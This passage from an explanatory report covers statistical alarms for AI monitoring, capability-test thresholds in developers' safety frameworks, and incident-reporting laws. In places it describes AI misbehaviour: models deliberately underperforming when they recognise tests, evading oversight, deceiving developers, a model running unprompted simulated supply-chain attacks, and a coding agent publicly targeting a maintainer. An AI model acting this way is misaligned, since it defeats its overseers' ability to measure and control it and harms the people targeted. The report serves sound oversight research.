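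People rarely keep to a testing plan. They look at interim results, stop when the results look bad, and carry on when they are unclear. With an ordinary statistical test, each extra look adds to the chance of a false alarm. Anytime-valid tests limit the chance of ever raising a false alarm, however often anyone looks.

They work like a betting game. A sceptic starts with $1 and, before each run, bets against the claim that all is well. An out-of-scope action multiplies the sceptic's money by 4 and a clean run multiplies it by 0.97, the same likelihood ratios as in Wald's test. If the true rate of out-of-scope actions is 1%, the average multiplier is 0.01 × 4 + 0.99 × 0.97, which is 1 apart from rounding, so the game is fair. The sceptic's money is then a martingale, a quantity whose expected next value equals its present value.

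Someone who plays a fair game without borrowing is unlikely ever to become rich. Ville's inequality limits the probability that the sceptic's money ever reaches 1/*α* dollars to at most *α*. If the developer raises the alarm at $100, the chance of a false alarm is at most 1% over the entire life of the monitor. Four events are enough to raise it if they come with at most 30 clean runs, which is slightly stricter than Wald's 33. *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates* (2026) explains that the more familiar Markov's inequality controls such a quantity at a single moment, while Ville's covers its whole path.

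The sceptic's money at any moment is an e-value, a measure of evidence that can't be negative and averages at most 1 when all is well. Each bet must be fixed before its result is known, but it may depend on anything earlier. According to *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (2026), the limit on false alarms therefore holds even when auditors choose each new test based on previous results. *ToolChain-CRC* (2026) proposes such an alarm for agents that use tools. The operator can check it after each tool call and then stop the agent or refer the case to a person.

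Permanent protection from false alarms makes late changes slower to detect. After 1,000 good runs the sceptic has less than a millionth of a dollar left, so a change at that point would take hundreds of runs to show, as it would with Wald's score without a lower bound. The Shiryaev–Roberts procedure shortens this delay by starting a new bet at every observation and adding up the winnings, but it controls only the average number of observations before a false alarm.

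### How the methods performed on AI systems

The following studies deal with inaccurate predictions, wrong answers and faulty text, which happen often enough for researchers to count. None of them tested an alarm on a catastrophic incident.

*WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) monitored neural networks that made predictions from tabular data or images. Its monitor scores how unusual each new case is compared with a set of reference cases. If nothing has changed, the scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the monitor bets against an even spread. The main baseline was an earlier method that directly tracks how often the true value falls outside the model's predicted range. The table gives the average number of observations between a harmful change and the alarm, over 200 repetitions.

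| Data | WATCH, at most a 1% chance of ever raising a false alarm | Baseline, same limit | WATCH, average run length of 20,000 | Baseline, same limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical spending | 116 | 537 | 102 | 111 |
| Bicycle hire | 190 | 603 | 156 | 154 |
| Superconductors | 173 | 803 | 143 | 193 |

WATCH was more than three times as fast under the stricter limit, but most of that advantage disappeared when both methods only had to meet an average run length. It was also no faster than an older betting monitor that lacked its main innovation, reweighting the reference cases when the inputs shift mildly. The reweighting instead reduced needless alarms. In one test on medical spending, the mix of people changed without making the predictions less reliable, and only the older monitor raised an alarm.

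*E-valuator* (Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues, 2026) monitors language-model agents as they solve mathematics problems or answer questions in several steps. A second model, the verifier, scores the agent's work after each step, and E-valuator turns the scores into a sequential test of whether the run will end in a wrong answer. A false alarm means stopping a run that would have succeeded. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from several documents, the researchers set a false-alarm limit of 40%. E-valuator caught 78% of the failing runs and raised false alarms on 31% of the successful ones. When the researchers applied the limit directly to the verifier's scores, they caught 84% of the failing runs, but false alarms rose to 60%.

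A false-alarm rate of 31% may be tolerable for saving computing time, but it would be far too high for warnings to outside organisations. Stricter limits need more data. Sadhuka and colleagues learn both the likelihood ratio and the threshold from past runs with known outcomes. Their formula implies that a 1% limit, split as they split it, requires at least 765 successful runs just to set the threshold. They set it from data because Ville's threshold of 1/*α* is guaranteed to keep false alarms within the limit only if the likelihood ratio is exact, and theirs is estimated. When they tried a variant of Ville's threshold with estimated ratios, false alarms exceeded the limit on two of the three datasets in their main comparison. They mention early detection of harmful runs as a possible future use.

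In *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset*, Itkin (2026) tried to detect the point within a single answer where a language model starts making claims that its source documents do not support. The test set had 2,700 answers, 943 of which contained at least one unsupported passage. Itkin measured delay in tokens, the words or word pieces a model produces one at a time, and set every detector to an average run length of 100 tokens, meaning an average of 100 tokens before a false alarm. Among the hallucinations it caught, a neural network combined with CUSUM had an average delay of 11.5 tokens, compared with 30.8 for a simple linear classifier that judged each token separately.

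About two-thirds of the improvement came from a better classifier that still judged each token separately, which cut the delay to 17.9 tokens. Adding CUSUM, which accumulates evidence across tokens, saved another 4.5. These delays exclude the hallucinations that the detectors missed. The fastest detector caught 24% of hallucinations, the linear classifier 31% and the better classifier 40%. If a miss counts as a delay lasting until the end of the answer, the average delay is between 56 and 66 tokens. The false-alarm limit was also generous. Answers averaged about 120 tokens, so an average run length of 100 allows roughly one false alarm per answer.

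Itkin also calculated how fast any detector could be. If the average run length has to be at least *γ*, the average delay can't be much shorter than

ln *γ* / *D*,

where *D* is the average evidence from each observation after the change, in the same logarithmic units as Wald's score. The formula is strictly a limit for very rare false alarms. With *γ* at 100 and *D* estimated at 3.5, it gives 1.3 tokens, about a ninth of the best measured delay. Most of the gap arose because the detector's score captured less than a quarter of the evidence in its inputs. For anyone designing an alert, this makes better indicators a more promising investment than cleverer ways of adding up poor ones.

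An alert should ideally come before any harm, but Prinster and colleagues and Itkin measured how soon an alarm follows a change or a mistake. E-valuator does predict wrong answers during a run, but its data record only whether the final answer was right, so they can't show whether an alarm came before the agent's first error. In *Detection Is Not Early Warning*, De Negri, Sartori and colleagues (2026) tested for early warning directly, using repetition loops, in which a language model repeats itself until it reaches its length limit. They set each monitor to raise false alarms on at most 5% of healthy answers in a validation set. On two of three models, monitors that read the model's internal activity typically gave their first alarm 137 to 232 tokens before the loop began. On the third, the first alarm typically came after the loop had started.

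The usual measure of accuracy did not reflect these differences because it rates how well a monitor's highest score separates bad answers from good ones, wherever in the answer that score occurs. De Negri and colleagues found that monitors with practically equal ratings differed more than threefold in how much of the text just before a loop they flagged. A rule that only checked whether an answer had reached the length limit got an almost perfect rating, although it could never give a warning in time. A coordinator choosing a monitor should therefore ask how early it fires at a fixed false-alarm rate.

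### What the guarantees depend on

Every guarantee in this section depends on a baseline, which describes how the system behaves when all is well. Suppose a healthy agent takes out-of-scope actions in 2% of runs, but the developer believes the figure is 1%. The bets against "all is well" are then no longer fair, and the chance that the sceptic's $1 eventually reaches $100 rises from at most 1% to about 50%. There is no agreed baseline rate for out-of-scope actions, and a figure from one developer's tests may not apply to another's, because tasks and safeguards differ.

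A very high threshold does not make up for a poor baseline. *When Rank Rises as LLMs Degrade* (2026) describes a monitor for the training of a small language model. Its normal range was set from some healthy training runs, and it was then applied to another. It caught every deliberately induced fault within 60 steps, but it also raised a false alarm on the healthy run in all three trials, even though its thresholds were 12 to 20 standard deviations from normal. This happened because the thresholds were based on the fluctuation within each healthy run, which was smaller than the differences between healthy runs.

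The calculations for Wald's test also treat the runs as independent. If one faulty setting in the test network causes four out-of-scope actions on the same afternoon, the score passes 4.5, although the developer has learned of only one problem. Grouping related incidents before counting them reduces this error. Dependence is harder to remove once a model is in use, because users adapt to earlier answers and tools feed results back into later ones (Xie, 2026, *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models*). Even specialists can overlook such conditions. Prinster and colleagues corrected a theorem in WATCH because earlier versions left out an assumption needed to make successive measurements independent, though the correction did not affect their experiments.

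Developers also keep changing their models. Xie argues that after a significant change, operators may have to suspend the old guarantees and rebuild them for the new conditions. Until then, an alarm may only mean that the model is new. Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring Risks in Test-Time Adaptation*, avoid rebuilding by keeping the original model's error rate as a permanent reference. Their monitor raises an alarm when there is enough statistical evidence that the average error since deployment exceeds that reference by more than a chosen tolerance. This works for a model that adapts continually, but a sudden deterioration after a long good period takes time to move the average. When correct answers are unavailable, the method has to use the model's uncertainty as a substitute for its errors, so the guarantee depends on how well the two correspond.

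A system that reacts to being watched weakens all of these guarantees, because its results under observation may not represent its behaviour elsewhere.

For the gravest dangers, the most serious limit of this method is that the events are rare. If a serious out-of-scope action normally occurs in 1 run in 10,000, and in 4 in 10,000 when something is wrong, CUSUM with the same bound needs about 16,000 runs to detect the change, instead of 160. A developer can count milder and more frequent events instead, such as attempts that a filter blocked, but it needs evidence that these become more common before the serious ones do. Where even one occurrence would be a disaster, the developer should not wait for several, and the alert has to depend on a single event or on a test of what the model can do.

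## Alerts triggered by capability tests

Before using a capability test as an alarm, a developer has to decide what level of ability would be dangerous, what lower level will trigger the alarm, how wide the gap between them must be to keep the model from reaching the dangerous level before the next test, and how to respond if the alarm goes off.

In an if-then commitment, a developer promises to take stated precautions if a model reaches a stated level of ability. Mengesha and colleagues compare capability tests to tripwires. Most of the safety policies that AI companies have published compare test results with thresholds of this kind, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* by METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems.

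### Google DeepMind's early warning tests

The current version of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), dated 17 April, covers the models of Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory. It calls the dangerous level a critical capability level. Google identifies the main ways a model could lead to severe harm and sets the level at the minimum abilities a model would need to do so. For cyberattacks, a model reaches the critical level if it helps attackers enough to add expected harm on a severe scale, compared with a world without generative AI. The April version added lower "tracked" levels for some significant but less severe dangers.

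Google sets an alert threshold below each critical level to flag that a model may reach that level before its next full assessment. Google carries out a full assessment before it first releases a new frontier model outside the company. It assesses a later version only if that version has meaningful new abilities that could undermine the case for accepting its risks. The interval between assessments therefore varies, and Google may test more often or move the alert thresholds if rapid progress is using up what it calls the safety buffer.

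When a model reaches an alert threshold, Google estimates how close it is to the critical level, consults experts and draws up a response plan. The plan usually includes protection against theft of the model and safeguards on its use, such as monitoring. If Google judges that the model is still far from the critical level and its risks are acceptable, the plan may be to update the alert threshold.

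That last option makes sense when a test has proved too easy, but it also lets a developer dismiss an alert that the test has just triggered. The "then" half of the commitment is also partly unspecified. Google may choose the specific precautions only once a model reaches the critical level, because it can't always foresee what future models will require.

### The alarms on Gemini

According to Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), two earlier models, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, had already reached the alert threshold for cyber capabilities when the company tested Gemini 3 Pro in late 2025. Google had concluded that neither earlier model was at the critical level.

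To decide which abilities to test, Google studied more than ten of the most damaging cyberattacks of the previous 15 years. For each attack, it asked one or two specialists what each phase had cost the attackers, and it estimated how much of that phase AI could take over. It then worked with an outside partner to develop 50 challenges, 12 of them hard, each testing a single difficult step. A model gets 10 to 200 attempts at a challenge, and one success counts as solving it.

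The Gemini 2.5 models solved 6 of the 12 hard challenges. Gemini 3 Pro solved 11, which put it above the alert threshold. It found an unintended shortcut in two of the 11, but Google's specialists judged that it could probably have succeeded without one, so Google counted both as solved.

To find out whether Gemini 3 Pro was also at the critical level, Google used a newer set of 13 challenges that simulate attacks from start to finish. In preliminary results, the model completed none of them. Google concluded that the model was below the critical level, kept its existing safeguards and judged the model acceptable for release.

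The next model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, also reached the alert threshold but not the critical level, according to ConductAtlas' *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card*. In October 2026, Google reported that it could not rule out that Gemini 4 Argon, without safeguards, was "approaching" the critical level, in a passage the blogger thezvi quotes in *Gemini 4 Argon*. Google released Argon first to vetted cyber defenders, as Kovacs (2026) reports in *Google Launches Gemini 4 Argon With Guardrail-Free Access for Vetted Defenders*. The alert on Gemini 3 Pro had come more than ten months earlier, which gave Google time to prepare. But Google itself set both levels and judged how close each model was to them.

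Gemini 2.5 Deep Think reached Google's alert threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons, and at first Google could not rule out that it was at the critical level. Google's rule in such cases is to apply safeguards as if the model might be at that level. Further analysis then persuaded Google that the model was below it. Even if that analysis was right, the alert was not a false alarm, because it signals only that a model may be getting close to the critical level.

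Gemini 3 Pro did not reach the CBRN alert threshold, although it did notably better than Deep Think on a test about planning DNA cloning work. Its score on a test of virology laboratory skills had not changed significantly. Between the two models, Google had revised its framework to give more weight to expected real-world harm and less to ability alone. This may well be a better measure, but the change in threshold makes the lack of an alert hard to interpret. A developer that changes a threshold could avoid this problem by also publishing how the new model does against the old threshold.

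### Why the alarm should go off early

A developer that reports a danger only when the risk is already unacceptable leaves no time to build safeguards or check the test result. In *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) considers a hypothetical US government project to build AI that matches or exceeds people in all cognitive areas. She argues that the threshold for reporting an ability should be well below the threshold for unacceptable risk. One reason is that some dangers arise before release, such as the theft of a model that the developer is using only internally.

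Developers also have much less reason to dispute that a model has crossed a lower threshold, because crossing it leads only to a report and a harder test. If the only threshold is the one that stops a release, a developer has a strong commercial reason to deny that its model has crossed it. According to Mengesha and colleagues, developers' published thresholds differ substantially, and there is no reliable way to confirm that a model has crossed one.

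Other frameworks use the same two-step design. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) describes one that the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the social enterprise Concordia AI published in July 2025. Its "yellow lines" are early warnings that call for more protection and oversight, and its "red lines" can lead to restrictions on development or release. Under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, developers should define at least one level of risk that no current model has reached and estimate when their models will pass it. Authorities can use these estimates to plan before that happens.

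### How wide the margin has to be

Suppose a developer scores its models from 0 to 100 and considers 80 dangerous. Its models improve by 4 points a month, it tests them every 3 months, and a test can understate a model's ability by up to 6 points. A model that scores just below the alert threshold *A* may really be at *A* + 6, and by the next test it may have gained another 12 points. To be alerted before a model reaches 80, the developer has to set *A* no higher than 62.

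In general, if *D* is the dangerous level, *r* the rate of progress, *T* the time between tests and *e* the largest measurement error, the alert threshold has to satisfy

*A* ≤ *D* − (*rT* + *e*).

A model that scores 61 in January doesn't trigger an alert. At worst, its true ability is 67 and rises to 79 by April, when the next test detects this, one point below the dangerous level.

One point helps little if the safeguards take two months to build. The margin must then also cover those two months, so it grows to 4 × (3 + 2) + 6 = 26 points, and the threshold drops to 54.

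This margin is too small if models improve faster. At 8 points a month, the model that scored 67 in January passes 80 about seven weeks later, and the developer doesn't find out until April. The developer could test every six weeks and keep the threshold at 62, or keep testing quarterly and lower the threshold to 50. Progress is also uneven. Google's models went from solving 6 of the 12 hard cyber challenges to solving 11 in one generation, so a cautious developer would base *r* on the fastest improvement it has seen, not the average.

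Some developers have scheduled their tests by computing power instead of by date. Hastings-Woodhouse reports that, under the frameworks she reviewed, OpenAI was to test whenever effective compute (computing power adjusted for better algorithms) doubled, Anthropic when it quadrupled and Google DeepMind when it grew sixfold. As development speeds up, tests become more frequent, which keeps *rT* steadier. But the relationship between computing power and ability is poorly understood, and Hastings-Woodhouse recommends combining this trigger with regular reports and a list of abilities that developers must report whenever they appear. The EU code similarly calls for lighter tests at "trigger points" defined by factors such as training compute, stage of development and number of users.

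A wide margin triggers alerts well before a model becomes dangerous. If the test can also overstate ability by 6 points, a model that scores 62 may have a true ability of 56, which is six months from the danger level at a gain of 4 points a month. Under the cost-loss rule, the first response should therefore be inexpensive, such as a harder test or a notice to the people who would have to build the safeguards.

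### Decisions taken before proof

Anthropic and OpenAI have repeatedly tightened safeguards because they could not exclude a danger, before they had established that it was real.

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) safeguards, which are meant for models that could substantially help people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The evidence in Anthropic's *System card* (2025) came from biological tests, including trials of how much the model helped people plan to acquire biological weapons, attempts by experts to get dangerous help from it, and virology questions. Anthropic had not shown that the model gave enough help to require ASL-3, but could not rule it out. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) argues that the new safeguards met the company's own standard, but the public version is redacted,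 so outsiders can check only part of the argument.

Under its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI rates a model's dangerous abilities High if they could make existing routes to severe harm more dangerous, and Critical if they could open new ones. In February 2025, the system card for its research tool, deep research, reported that several biology tests put OpenAI's models "on the cusp" of helping novices create known biological threats. OpenAI expected models to reach that point soon. In July 2025, it treated ChatGPT agent, which carries out tasks on a computer, as High in biology and chemistry, although the system card states that OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the agent could give a novice this kind of help. OpenAI switched on the safeguards for the High level, including constant automated monitoring for dangerous biological content.

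The programming model GPT-5.3-Codex, released on 5 February 2026, was the first model OpenAI treated as High in cybersecurity. A model is High if it removes bottlenecks that currently limit the scale of cyberattacks, for example by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets. According to the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card*, OpenAI lacked definitive evidence that the model could do this but could not rule it out. OpenAI added monitoring and reserved the more advanced cyber uses for vetted customers.

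On 7 August 2026 OpenAI announced that it "cannot rule out" that its unreleased model GPT-6 Astra was at the Critical level in cybersecurity. Before reaching a conclusion, it paused internal work on Astra that did not meet strengthened controls, as Reuters reported in *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra*. On 1 September OpenAI confirmed the Critical rating, its first, and limited access to Astra's full cyber abilities to a small group of testers, according to Axios in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools*. Two days later it began a wider release of a version that refuses advanced cyber requests.

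For 25 days, then, OpenAI took precautions because Astra might be Critical. If it had waited for the confirmed rating, staff could have gone on using a Critical model under weaker controls for most of August. On 28 September, the UK's AI Security Institute reported on tests of a pre-release Astra with OpenAI's cyber safeguards switched off. In 29.2% of simulated runs, Astra carried out an unprompted supply-chain attack, which reaches its targets through software they depend on. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did so in 6.3% of runs, according to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests*. The result supports the decision to take precautions, but it partly measures what Astra was inclined to do, so it does not directly test the Critical rating.

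Such decisions are hard to judge afterwards. If no attack follows, the model may have been harmless or the safeguards may have worked. As models improve, more of them will also meet the "cannot rule out" standard, including some that are still harmless. Like the monitor's single flag in the coordinator's case, meeting this standard can justify a minor precaution but not a burdensome one.

### How the tests can fail

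A capability test can trigger an alert only at levels it can measure. METR estimates the length of task that a model completes half the time, based on how long the task would take a skilled person. In May 2026, METR warned in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks. It put an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more. If a developer had set an alert threshold at 40 hours, it could not have used this test to determine whether the model had reached it.

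Google's test for AI that automates AI research has the same weakness. It used five of the seven tasks in a benchmark called RE-Bench, each of which takes a person several hours. As Google points out, a model that does badly on such a narrow set of tasks is unlikely to speed up research much. A high score would be harder to interpret, because real research involves far more than these tasks. For this danger, Google can also check its own records of how much AI is speeding up its researchers' work, a measure that has no upper limit.

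A test can also be too hard. A model that can complete 20% of realistic attacks would still fail all 13 of Google's new challenges about 5% of the time, if we treat them as a random sample. Scores on long tasks can also rise suddenly. Suppose an attack has five stages and a model has a 50% chance of completing each one, independently of the others. It completes the whole attack in 3% of attempts. If its success rate at each stage rises to 80%, it completes the whole attack in 33% of attempts. A developer that also records how many stages the model completes will notice the growing danger much sooner.

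Tests can also miss a dangerous capability because of weak elicitation. Elicitation means getting a model to do its best, for instance by giving it good tools, clear instructions and enough time. Google acknowledges that other people may put far more effort into this than its own testers do. The number of attempts alone can decide the result. A model that succeeds at a challenge in 1% of attempts has about a 10% chance of solving it within 10 attempts and an 87% chance within 200. Better tools can also make a model more dangerous after the test, even if the model stays the same.

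The margin is also too narrow if a model recognises the test and deliberately underperforms. In the example above, a model that scored 61 after holding back 15 points could already be at 82, past the dangerous level. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) covers evaluation awareness and deliberate underperformance as a separate topic in its CBRN assessment. According to thezvi, Argon is much more aware of being tested, though the evidence is mixed on how much this affected the results.

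Google also could not rule out that Argon was approaching the tracked level for stealth and situational awareness. A model at that level can get around basic oversight and work out relevant details of its setting, possibly including whether it is being tested. An alert for this ability therefore makes low scores on all the other tests less reassuring, and the developer should also widen the margins on those tests.

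Other tests can raise false alarms because they measure only part of what an attacker needs. Google treats the knowledge tested by multiple-choice biology questions as necessary but not sufficient for causing harm. Outside testers found that Gemini 3 Pro might save time for people with technical training, but gave little help to those with less training and sometimes hindered them. An alarm based only on the questions could have gone off for a model that gave novices no real help. A trial in a real laboratory is better evidence, and Google drew on early results from one that compared novices using AI with novices using only the internet. But that trial tested an earlier Gemini model, so its results came too late to serve as an alarm for that model and did not directly measure the new one.

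### Thresholds in words or in numbers

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the frameworks of 12 companies in December 2025, using 65 criteria based on risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%.

Every company scored below 25% on stating how much risk it would tolerate. Many thresholds used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without a measurable condition. Most companies also used noncommittal phrases such as "may consider" when describing major steps like a pause in development. Outsiders can't tell from such wording whether an alert should have been triggered or whether the company kept its promise.

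These scores measure what the documents commit to, and a company may do more or less in practice. Stelling and colleagues, who did the study at the non-profit SaferAI, scored the documents against a standard that three of the researchers had helped write. The standard includes practices that other industries developed over decades, while the AI industry is still young. But a company that adopted its peers' best practice on every criterion would score 54%, three times the median, so the industry's youth only partly explains the low scores.

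The assessment predates Google's April 2026 framework. That framework still gives no figures for its alert thresholds and says that its assessments often involve subjective analysis. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, from the newsletter frontierrisk, welcomes the new tracked levels but criticises the framework for relying on internal judgement with limited accountability to outsiders.

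Developers have good reasons to describe the dangerous level in words rather than numbers. The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), a report from the leading developers' industry body, notes that even setting a threshold for advanced cyber risks can be difficult. A numerical threshold is tied to a particular test, and tests go out of date. If Google had defined its critical cyber level as 9 of the 12 hard challenges, Gemini 3 Pro would have crossed it despite failing every simulated attack. Google also has no historical data for calculating the harm that automated AI research might do, so any precise figure would overstate what Google knows.

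Relying on judgement is risky because the result depends on who is judging. As thezvi argues, an overall assessment works when a company has a strong safety culture and follows the spirit of its rules, but fails completely when its leaders only want to appear safe. He finds the major laboratories' decisions reasonable so far, but says none of them is willing to commit to anything.

Stelling and colleagues ask for measurable conditions, which can be quantitative or qualitative. For example, two testers could agree on whether a model "completes a realistic attack from start to finish without human help", even though that condition contains no number. Numbers are more useful for the alert threshold, where a mistake may lead to nothing worse than an extra test and the developer can replace the figure when the test becomes too easy. The dangerous level needs a description that still applies when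 the tests change, and someone other than the developer should judge whether a model has reached it.

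## Alerts triggered by incidents

After an incident, an AI developer no longer has to infer the danger from test scores, but someone still has to decide whether the incident is serious enough to report. Legislators in California, New York and the European Union have set some of the criteria for the most advanced models, and most of these require serious harm to have already occurred.

### What the law obliges developers to report

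The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, obliges developers of frontier models to report "critical safety incidents". A frontier model is one whose training took more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The law lists four kinds of critical safety incident:

- unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers it learns in training), or their alteration or theft, that results in death or bodily injury
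- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised
- loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury
- a model's use of deception to subvert its developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this and in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve expert-level help with a CBRN weapon, a cyberattack or serious crime that a model commits without meaningful human oversight, or a model's escape from the control of its developer or user.

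New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act copies these definitions almost word for word but gives developers much less time to report incidents (New York State Senate, *An Act to amend the general business law*, 2026). The governor signed the final version on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

In the EU, Article 73 of the AI Act covers "high-risk" AI systems, such as those used in critical infrastructure. A separate code of practice covers general-purpose models that pose systemic risks. The table gives the Article 73 deadlines from the Act as adopted in 2024.

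| Rule | Event | Must harm have occurred? | Deadline | Recipient | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Critical safety incident | Yes, except for deception of the developer | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Office of Emergency Services; for the 24-hour notice, a suitable authority such as the police | 1 January 2026 |
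| New York, RAISE Act | The same four kinds | Yes, with the same exception | 72 hours from a determination or reasonable belief; 24 hours for an imminent risk | A new office in the Department of Financial Services; for the 24-hour notice, a suitable authority | 1 January 2027 |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Death or serious harm to health, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, breach of fundamental-rights law, or serious harm to property or the environment | Yes, with a partial exception for fundamental rights | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for critical infrastructure | National market surveillance authority | 2 August 2026 in the original timetable, but largely dependent on rules since postponed |
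| EU code of practice | Similar harms involving a general-purpose model, or a serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of its weights | Usually, but a serious breach is enough | 2 days for critical infrastructure, 5 for a breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other harm | The European Commission's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | August 2025, for companies that signed |

The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), in force since 27 July, delays the obligations for high-risk systems. According to Leaseurope's *New application dates high risk AI system rules*, they now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems and from 2 August 2028 to systems embedded in products. Article 73 covers only high-risk systems, so it will probably have little practical effect before those dates, even if it formally applies earlier. The amendments did not roll back duties already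 in force, including those on general-purpose models.

The two state laws also start their reporting periods at different moments. California gives a developer 15 days from discovering a critical safety incident, which leaves some room to delay deciding that an event qualifies. New York's 72 hours start once the developer knows enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred. Both laws limit the time from detecting an incident to reporting it, but not the time taken to detect it, so neither period could have started in the months before Anthropic discovered its models' break-ins.

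Based on the public facts, those break-ins probably weren't critical safety incidents, because nobody has reported injuries or damage on the required scale. The agent's breach of the payroll company in the invented case wasn't one either, but the EU code might require a report within five days if the breach counted as serious. In the United States, ordinary data-breach law might apply instead. CNA explained in September 2026 that all 50 states require companies to notify people when certain personal data leaks, but it found no broad legal duty to disclose dangerous model behaviour that has not yet caused concrete harm.

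In California, developers with annual revenue above $500 million can face a penalty of up to $1 million for failing to report. Smaller frontier developers have the same duty but do not face this penalty. New York's maximum rises to $3 million for repeated violations. These sums may do little to change when the largest companies find it in their interest to report.

SB 53 also requires large developers to submit summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, normally every three months, whether or not an incident has occurred. They can do this through the portal described in Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*, where members of the public can also report critical safety incidents. The summaries could reveal a danger earlier than an incident report would, but a quarterly schedule is too slow for an urgent warning.

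### Eight gates for sorting incidents

The laws say little about which lesser events deserve attention. Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, propose a framework for deciding when an incident needs an international response. They started with 27 possible criteria from AI regulation, incident databases and other fields, and reduced them to eight. An assessor takes each incident through the criteria in order:

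1. Was AI a causal factor? The assessor records how confident the answer is, and discards the incident if AI played no part.
2. Does a legal exclusion apply? The framework adds none of its own but accepts existing ones, such as those for military systems.
3. Did a model help with a CBRN weapon, did its weights leak, or did its developer lose control of it? Any of these leads to immediate escalation, even without confirmed harm.
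4. Does the incident share a root cause with earlier ones within a set period? If so, the assessor treats them as one cluster. The shared cause can be a technical fault, a model's capability or the context of use.
5. Has harm of a recognised type occurred, and is it at Level 4 (severe) or Level 5 (catastrophic)?
6. Is the incident spreading across borders, so that containing it requires international coordination?
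7. Would permanent damage in one country affect others? The assessor considers whether people can contain the event, regain control, restore the technical systems and repair the effects on society.
8. Was this a near miss that exposed a weakness in other systems or countries?

The possible outcomes are "escalate", "alert" and "discard". An incident escalates if it meets a condition at gate 3, or if it reaches Level 4 at gate 5 and spreads across borders. An incident that does not escalate leads to an alert, meaning shared information or practical help, if it is a revealing near miss or matters to other countries. "Discard" means only that no international response is needed, so a national authority may still want to know about the incident.

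Gomez and colleagues left intent out of their framework because an assessor can rarely establish it in time. International health rules likewise require notice of certain outbreaks, whether natural or deliberate. Leaving intent out also avoids the problem with the US definition of a control incident, which excludes agents that an attacker has hijacked.

### The test on ten incidents

Gomez and colleagues tested the framework by taking ten incidents through the gates and asking what evidence was available at different times. They then varied details, such as the number of countries affected, to see when the outcome would change.

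| Incident | Outcome |
|---|---|
| A group linked to China used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to spy on critical infrastructure in several countries | Escalate |
| Users of the Grok image generator made sexualised images of people without their consent, at a peak of about 6,700 an hour | Escalate |
| Researchers entered an exposed database at Moltbook, an agent platform, and obtained 35,000 email addresses and 1.5 million access tokens | Alert |
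| About 500,000 ChatGPT users a week showed risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts | Escalate |
| A coding agent researched and publicly targeted a software maintainer who had rejected its code | Alert |
| Indian authorities disrupted an alleged ricin plot in which AI's role was unconfirmed | Discard |
| The Israeli military reportedly used AI to identify targets | Discard |
| OpenAI allegedly failed to alert the authorities to violent conversations with a user who later carried out a school shooting | Discard |
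| Russian military intelligence funded a campaign of AI-generated fake news | Escalate |
| A pro-Kremlin network of more than 280 websites planted disinformation for AI models to learn | Escalate |

The Grok images and the ChatGPT users qualified because of clustering at gate 4, which let the assessors judge thousands of images or conversations together. A single image or conversation would have scored too low. The Moltbook case had a realised severity of only 2 or 3, but it qualified under the near-miss gate because it could have reached 4 or 5 if criminals had found the database first.

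Some of the outcomes do not follow clearly from the rules. Gomez and colleagues write that clustering let the Grok and ChatGPT cases escalate at the severity gate, which requires Level 4, though they also write that neither case reached Level 4 in any single category of harm under the scale's numerical descriptions. Both cases scored Level 3 in several categories, but the framework has no way to add categories together, so on a strict reading neither should have escalated. The assessors may still have been right about how serious the cases were, but they relied on judgement beyond the written rule.

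Gate 3 leaves similar room for disagreement. The espionage case escalated immediately, although a case of people directing a model to spy does not clearly meet any of the gate's three conditions. The case of the coding agent that targeted the maintainer led only to an alert, even though Gomez and colleagues classify it under loss of control, which is one of those conditions.

The discarded cases show that a strict causal requirement can exclude incidents that merit follow-up. The framework stopped assessing the ricin case because AI's role was uncertain, although the possible harm was grave and requesting more information would have taken little effort. It also discarded the school shooting case, in which a company allegedly had a warning sign and told nobody, because AI was a possible means of detecting the danger rather than its cause. A coordinator that wants to learn from failed alerts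 like this one needs another way to collect them.

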